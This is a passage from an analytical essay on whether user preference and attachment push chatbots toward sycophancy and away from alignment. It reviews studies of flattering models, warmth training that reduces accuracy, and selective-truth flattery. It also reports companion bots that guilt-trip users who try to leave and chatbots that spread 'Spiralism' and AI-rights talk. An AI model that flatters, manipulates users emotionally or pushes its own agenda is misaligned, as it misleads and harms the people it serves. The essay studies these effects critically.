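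So far, the traits look much the same from one model to the next. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian account of The Verge's August 2026 reporting, describes Spiralism as a doctrine that stayed surprisingly constant whichever model people used. The chatbots shared a vocabulary, a set of preoccupations and the aim of promoting AI rights. Newer models were more cautious about Spiralism but not immune to it.

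The same vocabulary seems to appear when AI systems pass messages directly to one another. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread through groups of AI agents, found that the affected models talked about resonance, frequencies, protocols and the persistence of consciousness. Most of this had little to do with the idea that was spreading.

The prediction seems to be failing, but the evidence is thin, and neither source properly tests it. The Verge's reporting covers many cases from 2025, and the themes in *Mind Viruses* came from the prompts that the researchers used to start the spread. A proper test would sort recent cases by route and compare them. Douglas also acknowledged that strains would take longer to appear if few people were affected, and the Spiral has become less common since GPT-4o was withdrawn.

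A related prediction has had mixed results. Douglas expected useful behaviour, such as campaigning for AI rights, to last while decorative features like spirals drifted or disappeared. Both have lasted, though Douglas did mention that spirals might be useful, perhaps because people and models associate them with growth.

### Evolution without genes

Several commenters on the essay doubted that evolution was the right comparison. One objected that language models do not evolve by Darwinian natural selection. Developers produce them by adjusting weights to predict text and earn rewards. Copying the weights introduces no errors for selection to act on, whereas human DNA picks up about one error per 250 million letters.

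This is right about weights, but Douglas's replicator is text, which changes as people copy it. Lopez found users writing seeds, testing them and posting them for others to try. So the seeds vary, copies somewhat resemble each other, and there is a reason for some to spread further than others, which is all Lewontin's conditions require.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI system could work out what persuades people and write it without trial and error. Someone replied that human culture combines trial and error with deliberate design. Cooks kept methods that worked, usually without knowing why, and a few people improved them on purpose. A chatbot may likewise write a persuasive seed deliberately, but users still decide which seeds to repost.

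A third commenter offered a simpler explanation, which fits the evidence better than a spreading parasite does. Vaguely spiritual talk delights some users, so training on approval taught GPT-4o to produce it whenever a conversation leaned that way. The seeds and secret codes were mostly incidental. This would explain why cases multiplied soon after an update to one model and declined when that model was withdrawn. Other models can be led into the same state, but Lopez found almost none that entered it unprompted. If this explanation is right, such traits are much more likely to reach later models through developers' rewards and training data, as the goblins did, than through posts on Reddit.

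In their 2026 paper on AI identity, Jan Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect today's weak selection pressures to compound. A particular trait would build up this way only if developers kept letting it into new models. OpenAI's staff were tired of the goblins, so once the company had traced them, it removed the reward that favoured them and filtered its training data, which is roughly what it takes to push *h* back towards zero. A company has less reason to look for a trait that its users are fond of.

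## Do people prefer flattering models, and do they keep coming back to them?

Users' reactions can spread flattery only if people respond well to it, which they can do in several ways. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother, and it replies that he did nothing wrong. He may rate the answer highly, choose this chatbot over one that took his brother's side, or return to it after the next quarrel. He may also be better off, perhaps because he and his brother are speaking again.

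High ratings, repeated use and benefit to the user don't always go together. A man who asks a model about a quarrel with his brother might give the answer top marks and never open the app again, or he might use it every evening while his family stops inviting him to dinner. Ratings, choices and return visits influence training and release decisions, but developers seldom learn whether he made up with his brother. A benefit to users therefore influences selection mainly when it changes how they rate models, which ones they choose or whether they return.

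### Approval after a quarrel

Some of the strongest evidence that flattery attracts people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but eleven chatbots took the poster's side 51 percent of the time on average.

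The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight exchanges. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The instructions are in an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

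On seven-point scales, participants rated the approving version 0.46 points higher for quality and 0.61 points higher for how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. But afterwards they were more convinced that they had been right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply, with similar results. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI system, but it was just as likely to convince them that they were in the right.

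These experiments measured ratings and whether participants said they intended to return, but not whether they did. An intention stated minutes after a pleasant conversation may fade within a week.

Willingness to apologise is also only a rough measure of being better off. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so the disapproving version probably criticised some participants who had behaved well, and persuading them to apologise would do them no good. Because there was no neutral version, we can't tell how much of the gap came from approval and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

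In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, for three exchanges each. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed impartial. When asked which they would most like to go on talking to, 54.6 percent of participants chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random.

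The people who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views. In this study, the feeling of being understood therefore seems to have come largely from agreement, rather than from an accurate description of the user's problem, which would be a good reason to prefer a chatbot.

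The neutral chatbot was more reserved than the ones people normally use, because a second step removed any validating language left in its replies. The study therefore shows that most people prefer a chatbot that affirms them to one that hardly does, but not that they want more affirmation than ChatGPT already gives them.

### When more flattery makes a chatbot less popular

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more sycophancy. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money or how much of it to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and for some of the decisions they then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

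This chatbot sometimes behaved much like an ordinary commercial one, and sometimes had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Even the ordinary version was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77 percent.

Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower on five-point scales, by about 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. About 65 percent of the time, they said they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and they said so 1.5 percentage points less often after using the more sycophantic version. They had some reason to answer honestly, because the researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1 percent of participants.

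The difference in choices is small enough to be due to chance. But the experiment was large, and its margin of error runs from about 3 points against the more sycophantic version to 0.1 points in its favour. This is good evidence that people have no substantial preference for extra flattery, at least in decisions like these. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. All 54 other models they checked also raised more considerations in favour of the option the user was leaning towards than against it.

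The choice of model mattered more than the flattery. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than if it ran on GPT-4o. So the model that thousands of people campaigned to save lost to a successor among people who didn't know which one they were using. (Nobody is likely to grow attached to a chatbot in four minutes of talk about investments.)

Some of the decisions in this experiment had a correct answer, so it measures whether people were better off better than most experiments do. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also moved people away from their initial leanings, which 82 percent of the experts surveyed had not expected. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on people's choices overall, but it made them more certain of their answers than the ordinary one did. Participants'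 mild preference for the ordinary chatbot was therefore in line with their interests.

Outside experiments, some users notice flattery and resent it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Some users had tested the chatbot for flattery. One proposed deliberately bad business ideas to ChatGPT and found that it supported all of them. Others pretended to be somebody else, or asked Claude or Gemini the same question. People who caught the chatbot flattering them described frustration and a loss of trust.

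The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample is weak evidence of how many users notice it. The posts also don't show whether the people complaining used ChatGPT any less. Noshin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some participants said they had responded to sycophancy by relying less on AI. But many of the Reddit users worked around it, for example by instructing the chatbot to adopt a different persona. A user who does this rejects the flattery but keeps using the chatbot, so a retention test still counts his visits in favour of the version that flattered him.

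Other users wanted the affirmation, including people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, who described it as emotional support. Noticing flattery does not put everyone off, and those who still want it may be among the most likely to become attached.

### Why the results differ

Another experiment helps to explain the disagreement because it varied a related trait in steps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a Llama model that differed in how hard they tried to befriend the user. At the friendly end, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers adjusted this behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern of numbers in the model's internal calculations, which gave them more precise control than written instructions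 would. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | Versions compared | Topic | Contact | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | Approving, disapproving | User's own conflict | One conversation | Ratings, intention to return, willingness to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (choice) | Affirming, neutral, challenging | Personal problem | Three short conversations | Choice |
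| Ibrahim and colleagues (three weeks) | The same three, or no chatbot | Personal dilemmas | 12 conversations | Ratings, well-being |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Mostly economic decisions | Six or seven short conversations | Ratings, choice, accuracy |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five degrees of friendliness | Personal or political | Every weekday for four weeks | Ratings, attachment, well-being |

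Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much flattery the studies tested. Cheng's participants met either approval or condemnation, and unsurprisingly preferred approval. Conlon and Schwardmann started from the level of flattery that people already get and found no demand for more. Both results make sense if people like a moderate amount best. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern for friendliness: moderately friendly versions appealed most, and the friendliest put people off. On their scale, where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the friendliest version, the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28. Friendliness is not the same as agreement, so this supports the explanation only by analogy.

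If people do like a moderate amount of flattery best, selection by users would make blunt models more flattering and very flattering models less so. Biologists call this *stabilising selection*. Their standard example is birth weight, because very small and very large babies have historically been less likely to survive. OpenAI went back to a less flattering model after users mocked its April 2025 update, which fits this pattern. But the amount of flattery people like best may still be bad for them.

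People's preference for flattery also depends on the topic. Few people take pride in their first guess about a stock price, and in several of the economic tasks a wrong answer cost participants a bonus. A quarrel involves a person's opinion of herself, and she isn't paid to judge it correctly. Chatbot Arena's voters likewise favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid claims about morals or their dealings with other people. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when someone's ego is involved.

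Flattery also works better when people don't recognise it. Cheng's participants often called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint they said this about as often of the approving version as of the disapproving one. A reply that gives three reasons why you were right is easier to mistake for analysis than one that says "Absolutely phenomenal question". Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, apparently because the combination seemed insincere. Similarly, in one of Cheng's experiments, approval increased trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply had a warm, human-like style. Flattery may therefore work best in a fairly dry style.

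People still seem to prefer flattering chatbots when they can compare them with others. Ibrahim's participants tried all three styles, and most chose the affirming one.

### What changes over a few weeks

First impressions of a friendly chatbot are a poor guide to how people will feel about it later. Kirk and colleagues found that, in the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than versions that avoided building a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging and the others more so. A developer that trains on reactions to single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly model after a month.

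Attachment grew over the same weeks. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and their sadness increased for every version, but faster for the friendlier ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers relate this to psychologists' distinction between liking something and wanting it. For example, a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year and still find it harder to go without one.

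This finding matters for the attachment argument because ratings measure how much users like a model, while return visits and protests may depend more on how much they want it. A model could become less enjoyable and harder to give up at the same time, and a company that looked only at ratings would think the model was losing its appeal.

The appeal of agreement may last longer than the appeal of friendliness. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People with the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. In Kirk's trial, the feeling of being understood declined for every version, and fastest for the friendliest. But the trials differed in many other ways, and half of Kirk's participants were discussing politics, so those differences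 could explain the contrasting results.

Neither trial is a good test of whether people come back by choice, because both scheduled the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also paid a $10 bonus to people who completed all twelve conversations. About 16 percent of those with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ clearly between the three styles. If affirmation strongly motivated people to return, fewer might have dropped out with the affirming chatbot, but the bonus probably hid any moderate effect.

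### Guilt at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer a more direct way to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms. On all five, chatbots used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave. Some made the user feel guilty, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" One described grabbing the user's wrist to stop him from going.

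These appeals significantly increased engagement in an experiment on a general sample of adults, so they can work on people without a long relationship with an AI companion.

De Freitas suggests that attached users may find such appeals especially hard to resist because two motives are at work. People turn to an attachment figure for comfort, and they feel driven to care for someone who seems distressed. A companion that begs its user to stay appeals to both, because leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need the user. De Freitas hypothesises that the tactics will therefore work better on more attached users, but leaves this for future research to test.

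People who keep talking to a chatbot after saying goodbye do not necessarily prefer it. They may reply out of guilt or politeness, or to argue, and then decide to delete the app. A company that measured only conversation length would count that conversation as a success. Measuring retention might reveal the mistake, as it did in Chai's test, where the longest conversations did not lead to the highest retention.

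These tactics should therefore spread most easily where companies measure or sell time spent in the app.

### Does heavy use mean that people benefit?

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day tended to do worse on measures of loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but these results give some reason to doubt this for the heaviest users.

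The researchers tested the effects of features such as voice and personality, but participants decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Something else, such as a divorce, could also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use.

The correlation between heavy use and loneliness can be misleading. Suppose that half of 200 people start out lonely, that lonely people are more likely to become heavy users, and that heavy use reduces each heavy user's loneliness by one point on a ten-point scale. Heavy users could still be lonelier on average than the others, even though heavy use made them less lonely.

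| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 60 people, now scoring 7 | 40 people, still scoring 8 |
| Not lonely at the start | 10 people, now scoring 2 | 90 people, still scoring 3 |
| Average loneliness | 6.3 | 4.5 |

Heavy users could end up lonelier on average even if the chatbot helped every one of them. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but that won't account for a marriage that breaks down in the second week. The link between heavy use and emotional dependence or problematic use is also hard to interpret, because someone who spends hours a day on a chatbot will probably score higher on scales that measure these almost by definition.

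To settle this question, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use. Kirk and colleagues came close by comparing people who talked to the model every weekday with a separate group who talked to it only once. Four weeks of regular conversations did not discernibly improve psychological or social health. But each conversation lasted only five to ten minutes, so the result is weak evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

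Randomised comparisons of different styles have found small effects or none. In the MIT trial, a more engaging voice did not leave people worse off than a neutral voice or text. In Ibrahim's trial, the affirming chatbot did not affect mood differently from the neutral one over three weeks. It left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others as before. The researchers planned this comparison only as exploratory, so it needs repeating.

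AI companions also appear to have real benefits. De Freitas reports that talking to one temporarily relieves loneliness, about as much as talking to a stranger does and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred each day over a week but did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did, although the two people had met briefly beforehand.

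Temporary relief could be very good for retention. A lonely man who feels better for an hour after each conversation with a chatbot has a reason to come back tomorrow. If the chatbot helped him to make friends, he might need it less. A retention test can therefore favour a product that does help people each time they use it over one that would help them more.

### Return visits over months

Companies' own records come closer to real behaviour than any of these experiments, but those made public don't show whether people are more likely to stay with a flattering model for six months or a year. The flattering GPT-4o update reportedly brought more people back each day in its A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. Chai's test lasted thirty days and did not measure flattery.

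The experiments can't establish whether people keep coming back to flattering models, because the effects they found could work either way. People may return because they feel understood, or leave because they get bored, distrust the model or find a better one. Those who tire of flattery may also switch to a rival without complaining, and surveys of current users would miss them.

An ordinary A/B test can't show whether flattery keeps people coming back over the long term, because the company usually gives the winning version to everyone, and both groups then use the same model. To measure the effect over a year, a company would have to keep a random group of users on the less flattering version for the whole year, then compare how many users in each group remained. It would also have to accept any losses from withholding the winning version.

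## Does making a model warmer make it less honest?

If people become attached to models largely because they are warm, selection for attachment will make models warmer. Whether it also makes them less honest depends on how strongly warmth and dishonesty are correlated.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father died in March and that he is putting his inheritance into his cousin's restaurant. His cousin says the restaurant can't fail, and the man asks the chatbot to confirm that the investment is safe. The chatbot could reply in any of four ways.

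| | Honest | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "I'm so sorry about your dad. I can see why you'd want his money to help the family. But restaurants do fail, so please don't put in more than you can afford to lose." | "I'm so sorry about your dad. He'd be proud of you, and with family in charge your money is safe." |
| **Cold** | "No. Restaurants often fail, and you could lose all of it." | "Yes. A business run by a relative carries no risk of loss." |

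Both warm replies comfort him, but the false one could cost him his inheritance. If users became equally attached to models that gave either warm reply, selection for attachment wouldn't directly favour falsehood. But people tend to prefer approval to criticism, which gives the false reply some advantage. Falsehood could also spread as a correlated response, if the training that makes a model warmer also makes it less likely to contradict people.

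### Five models trained to be warm

The best-known test of this is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's replies warmer. An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instructions. GPT-4o had to keep every fact while adding empathy and reassurance, as if talking to "a trusted friend".

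Ibrahim and colleagues then trained five models to imitate the warm replies. The smallest was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the largest was GPT-4o itself. The warm versions made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

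The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user said.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This pattern is worrying because people who confide in a chatbot when they are sad are probably more likely to become attached to it. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's public summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models will confirm that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

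Ibrahim and colleagues suggest how a model could learn to make mistakes from replies that kept all their facts. They propose that in human writing, warm language often appears where people are softening bad news or avoiding an argument. A model that learns to write warmly may therefore also become reluctant to contradict people.

Several checks support this explanation. The researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Across conditions, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on these conversations did little harm by itself. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest model got worse at general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm,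 without training it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

### Was warmth to blame?

A partial replication disputes this. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, point out that the original study did not train a version on ChatGPT's unaltered replies. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on both the original and the warm replies. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three models, calculated from their results.

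| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on these conversations made the small models less accurate whether or not the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the long, casual chats used in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

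The criticism is strong for small models but weaker for larger ones. All three of Shi's models had about 8 billion parameters, whereas Ibrahim's cold-trained models were much larger and lost little accuracy after the same kind of training. The cold versions aren't a perfect comparison, though, since giving short, direct answers might itself protect accuracy. Training the larger models on the original replies would help settle the question.

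Shi and colleagues next trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, again with warm replies. This time no model lost more than 3 points on any of the three tests in the table. Training on questions like those in the tests makes it easier to preserve accuracy, but the result shows that a model can learn a warm manner without getting many more facts wrong.

Honesty differs from accuracy, because a model can answer a neutral question correctly and then give a different answer under pressure. The MASK test looks for such contradictions. After the warm training, the three models' honesty scores fell by 23, 13 and 9 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest drop could be chance, but all three scores fell even though the models' accuracy on factual questions had barely changed. This fits the attachment argument fairly closely, since the warm models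 could still answer the questions but were less likely to keep the same answers under pressure.

The same prompts reduced honesty less when the tone of the example replies depended on the situation. These replies were direct about mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional about medicine, and warm only when somebody needed emotional support. Two of the three honesty scores still fell, by 8 and 6 points, but the third rose by 20. The firm examples may account for much of the difference, because they taught the models to disagree.

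The two studies also differ on the effect of emotion. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. On average, this did not consistently hurt the warm models more than the originals, and it made both kinds more honest on MASK. Ibrahim's finding about sadness therefore needs testing on more models and with other training methods.

### Sycophancy in current models

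The models in these experiments are old or small by late-2026 standards. The most useful evidence on newer models comes from Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), because *FIGS* scores sycophancy and coldness separately. A simulated user talks to each model for five messages, repeating requests, pushing back and mentioning personal troubles. A language model then judges whether the replies gave in or flattered without good reason, and whether they acknowledged what the user had shared. The judge's scores agree with human raters' scores about as well as the raters agree with each other.

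The eight models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on sycophancy in 64.4 percent of the relevant scenarios, and Grok 4.6, which did best, failed in 26.2 percent. Seven of the eight failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in at most 5.5 percent of the relevant scenarios. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures and preferred ones on which a DeepSeek model had failed, so we should not expect the same rates in everyday use.

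Grok was the exception on coldness, failing 26.4 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic about as often as Grok, at 27.4 percent, but failed on coldness only 0.9 percent of the time. So a model can be much more responsive to people's feelings than Grok is without being noticeably more sycophantic.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried different standing instructions. In one set, they told the models to put accuracy first, and in another, to hold their ground and acknowledge feelings in proportion.

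| Model | Instructions | Sycophancy failures | Coldness failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The accuracy instructions made both models much colder, even though neither model was told to be colder. Ibrahim and colleagues had found a link in the other direction, where asking for warmth led to more errors. But the balanced instructions cut sycophancy by more than half in both models without making either colder. The researchers had tuned these instructions against their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

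We can't tell from these results whether models become more flattering as their developers make them warmer. OpenAI says that the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but FIGS has no scores for GPT-4o or GPT-5 to compare with later models. We can say only that GPT-6 Astra, which responds to feelings almost every time, is one of the less sycophantic of the eight models.

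### Flattery in a neutral voice

If warmth and flattery are separate traits, some chatbots should flatter without being warm, and users may trust them more than warm flatterers. In Sun and Wang's experiment, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), sycophancy reduced trust in very friendly chatbots, but chatbots with a neutral manner seemed more authentic and earned more trust when they adapted their opinions to the user's. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, approval made people more certain that they were in the right, whether the reply sounded human or machine-like.

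A company that removed a chatbot's warmth to make it more honest might therefore end up with a more convincing flatterer.

A warm model could still mislead more people than a cold one that makes just as many mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, people agreed more with wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a less warm one. Warmth didn't change how they checked answers, and only seven participants mentioned it.

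### Getting to know the user

Most tests of sycophancy give the model no history with the user, but people who are attached to a model have usually talked to it for months. To see what difference this history makes, Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) asked 38 students to use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. Each student asked about 90 questions. The researchers then gave five models descriptions of other people's personal conflicts, sometimes with a student's conversation history or a short profile drawn from it, like the ones that chatbots with a memory keep.

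With a profile, some models became more likely to say that the person had done nothing wrong. This agreement rose by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when given the full conversations, but also when given invented conversations that said nothing about the student, so the length of the context may matter too. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either the profile or the conversations.

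Two of the models also wrote explanations of political topics. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views.

A model could therefore pass a company's honesty tests and still flatter its most devoted users, because it has the most information about them. But the result for GPT-5.1 suggests this isn't inevitable. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says there are many ways to personalise a model without making it too agreeable. A chatbot can remember that a woman is a nurse and explain a medical study to her in more detail, without automatically agreeing with her about it.

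### A flatterer that states only truths

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which true things to tell them. An "ideal Bayesian" is someone who changes her beliefs in response to evidence exactly as the rules of probability require.

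Suppose an inventor wants to know whether her device works. In fact it doesn't. Two customers test it every day, and each test has a 60 percent chance of a good result if the device works and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. (Chandra and colleagues used these probabilities in their simulations.) A chatbot sees both results and tells her one of them, which she assumes it picked at random.

She starts 50 percent confident that the device works. Each good result multiplies her odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and each bad result divides them by 1.5. One good result makes her 60 percent confident, and she reaches 99 percent once she has heard twelve more good results than bad ones.

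Each day, before the chatbot reports, she says whether she thinks the device works. The more confident she is, the more often she says yes. The chatbot then picks whichever true result supports what she said. When she says yes, it can report a good result if there is at least one, which happens on 64 percent of days. When she says no, it reports a good result only if both were good, which happens on 16 percent of days. If *p* is her confidence that the device works, then

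chance of hearing a good result = 0.16 + 0.48 × *p*

| Her confidence | Good results from the flatterer | Good results from an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 59% | 40% |

Once she is more than about 71 percent confident, she hears more good results than bad ones, so her confidence tends to keep rising. A few lucky results early can take her past this point. With these numbers, she has about a 15 percent chance of eventually becoming 99 percent sure that the device works, compared with less than 1 percent if the chatbot picks results at random. Everything the chatbot tells her is true, and her only mistake is assuming that it isn't choosing what she hears.

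Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who know that the chatbot may be flattering them and try to work out how often it does. These users were much less likely to become convinced of something false, but the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. A flattering chatbot that stated only truths was more dangerous to them than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Two real ChatGPT users who developed delusions, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, also came to suspect that it was flattering them but went on believing it.

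The model leaves out most of what protects people in real life. The inventor could talk to the customers herself, or notice that nobody is buying the device. She is most at risk if the chatbot is her main source of information, as it might be for someone who has withdrawn from friends and family. Warmth plays no part in the model, so a chatbot that reported only good results in a flat, technical voice would mislead her just as badly. Tests that count false statements would miss this kind of flattery, whatever the chatbot's tone.

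### Is the trade-off inherent?

The trade-off seems to come mostly from how developers usually make models warm. GPT-6 Astra became less sycophantic under the balanced instructions while still responding to people's feelings, which it could not have done if warmth required dishonesty. Shi and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o mini. Telling it to be warm all the time cut its trivia score from 73 to 62 percent, but of their instructions, the one that worked best asked for warmth about emotional matters and directness about facts. By offering adjustable tone settings, OpenAI also assumes that a model's manner can change without affecting what it says, which is possible, but OpenAI would have to test it.

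A small trade-off may remain. The accuracy instructions still produced less sycophancy than the balanced ones, by 5 to 18 points in the four models tested with both. Better instructions or training might close this gap, but nobody has shown they can close it completely.

Training on people's preferences can easily link warmth to agreement. Anderson and colleagues argue that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse supporting people with endorsing their beliefs. Suppose most raters prefer the warm false reply about the restaurant to the cold honest one. Their choices don't show whether they liked the sympathy or the false reassurance, so the reward model may reward both. If they compared the two warm replies instead, their choices would show whether they wanted the falsehood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training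 on examples of kind disagreement from skilled therapists.

These remedies take deliberate effort. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many developers of companion apps to keep using simple training methods like the one in their experiment. If they are right, the link between warmth and falsehood will last longest in the products people are most likely to become attached to.

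## How strong is the pressure, and does it favour misaligned models?

Users' preference for warm or flattering chatbots makes later models less aligned only if the versions users like best also tend to be less aligned than the others. This would be a correlated response, and the formula livestock breeders use to predict its size also applies to a company choosing between chatbots.

### The arithmetic of a side effect

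Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, give the formula as a product of three numbers. If a company always releases the candidate that scores highest on some metric, such as retention, then

expected change in alignment = *i* × *r* × *s*

The selection intensity, *i*, is how many standard deviations the winner's score is typically above the average candidate's. It is 1.16 for the best of five candidates, as in the earlier retention example. *r* is the correlation between the metric and alignment, and *s* is the standard deviation of alignment among the candidates. If all the candidates are equally aligned, *s* is zero and choosing between them can't make alignment worse.

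The table shows one round of choosing the best of five. "Very badly aligned" means at least two standard deviations below the average candidate.

| Correlation (*r*) | Expected change in alignment (standard deviations) | Chance that the released version is very badly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.23 | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| +0.2 | +0.23 | 1.2% |

If user attachment and alignment are uncorrelated, selecting for attachment doesn't make models less aligned on average, but it doesn't filter out badly aligned ones either. A very badly aligned candidate has the same chance of release as if the company had chosen at random. A slight negative correlation raises that chance by more than half.

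These figures are only illustrations. No developer has published the correlation between retention and alignment among its candidates, and alignment has no agreed scale. A candidate could be more honest than its rivals and also encourage more dependence.

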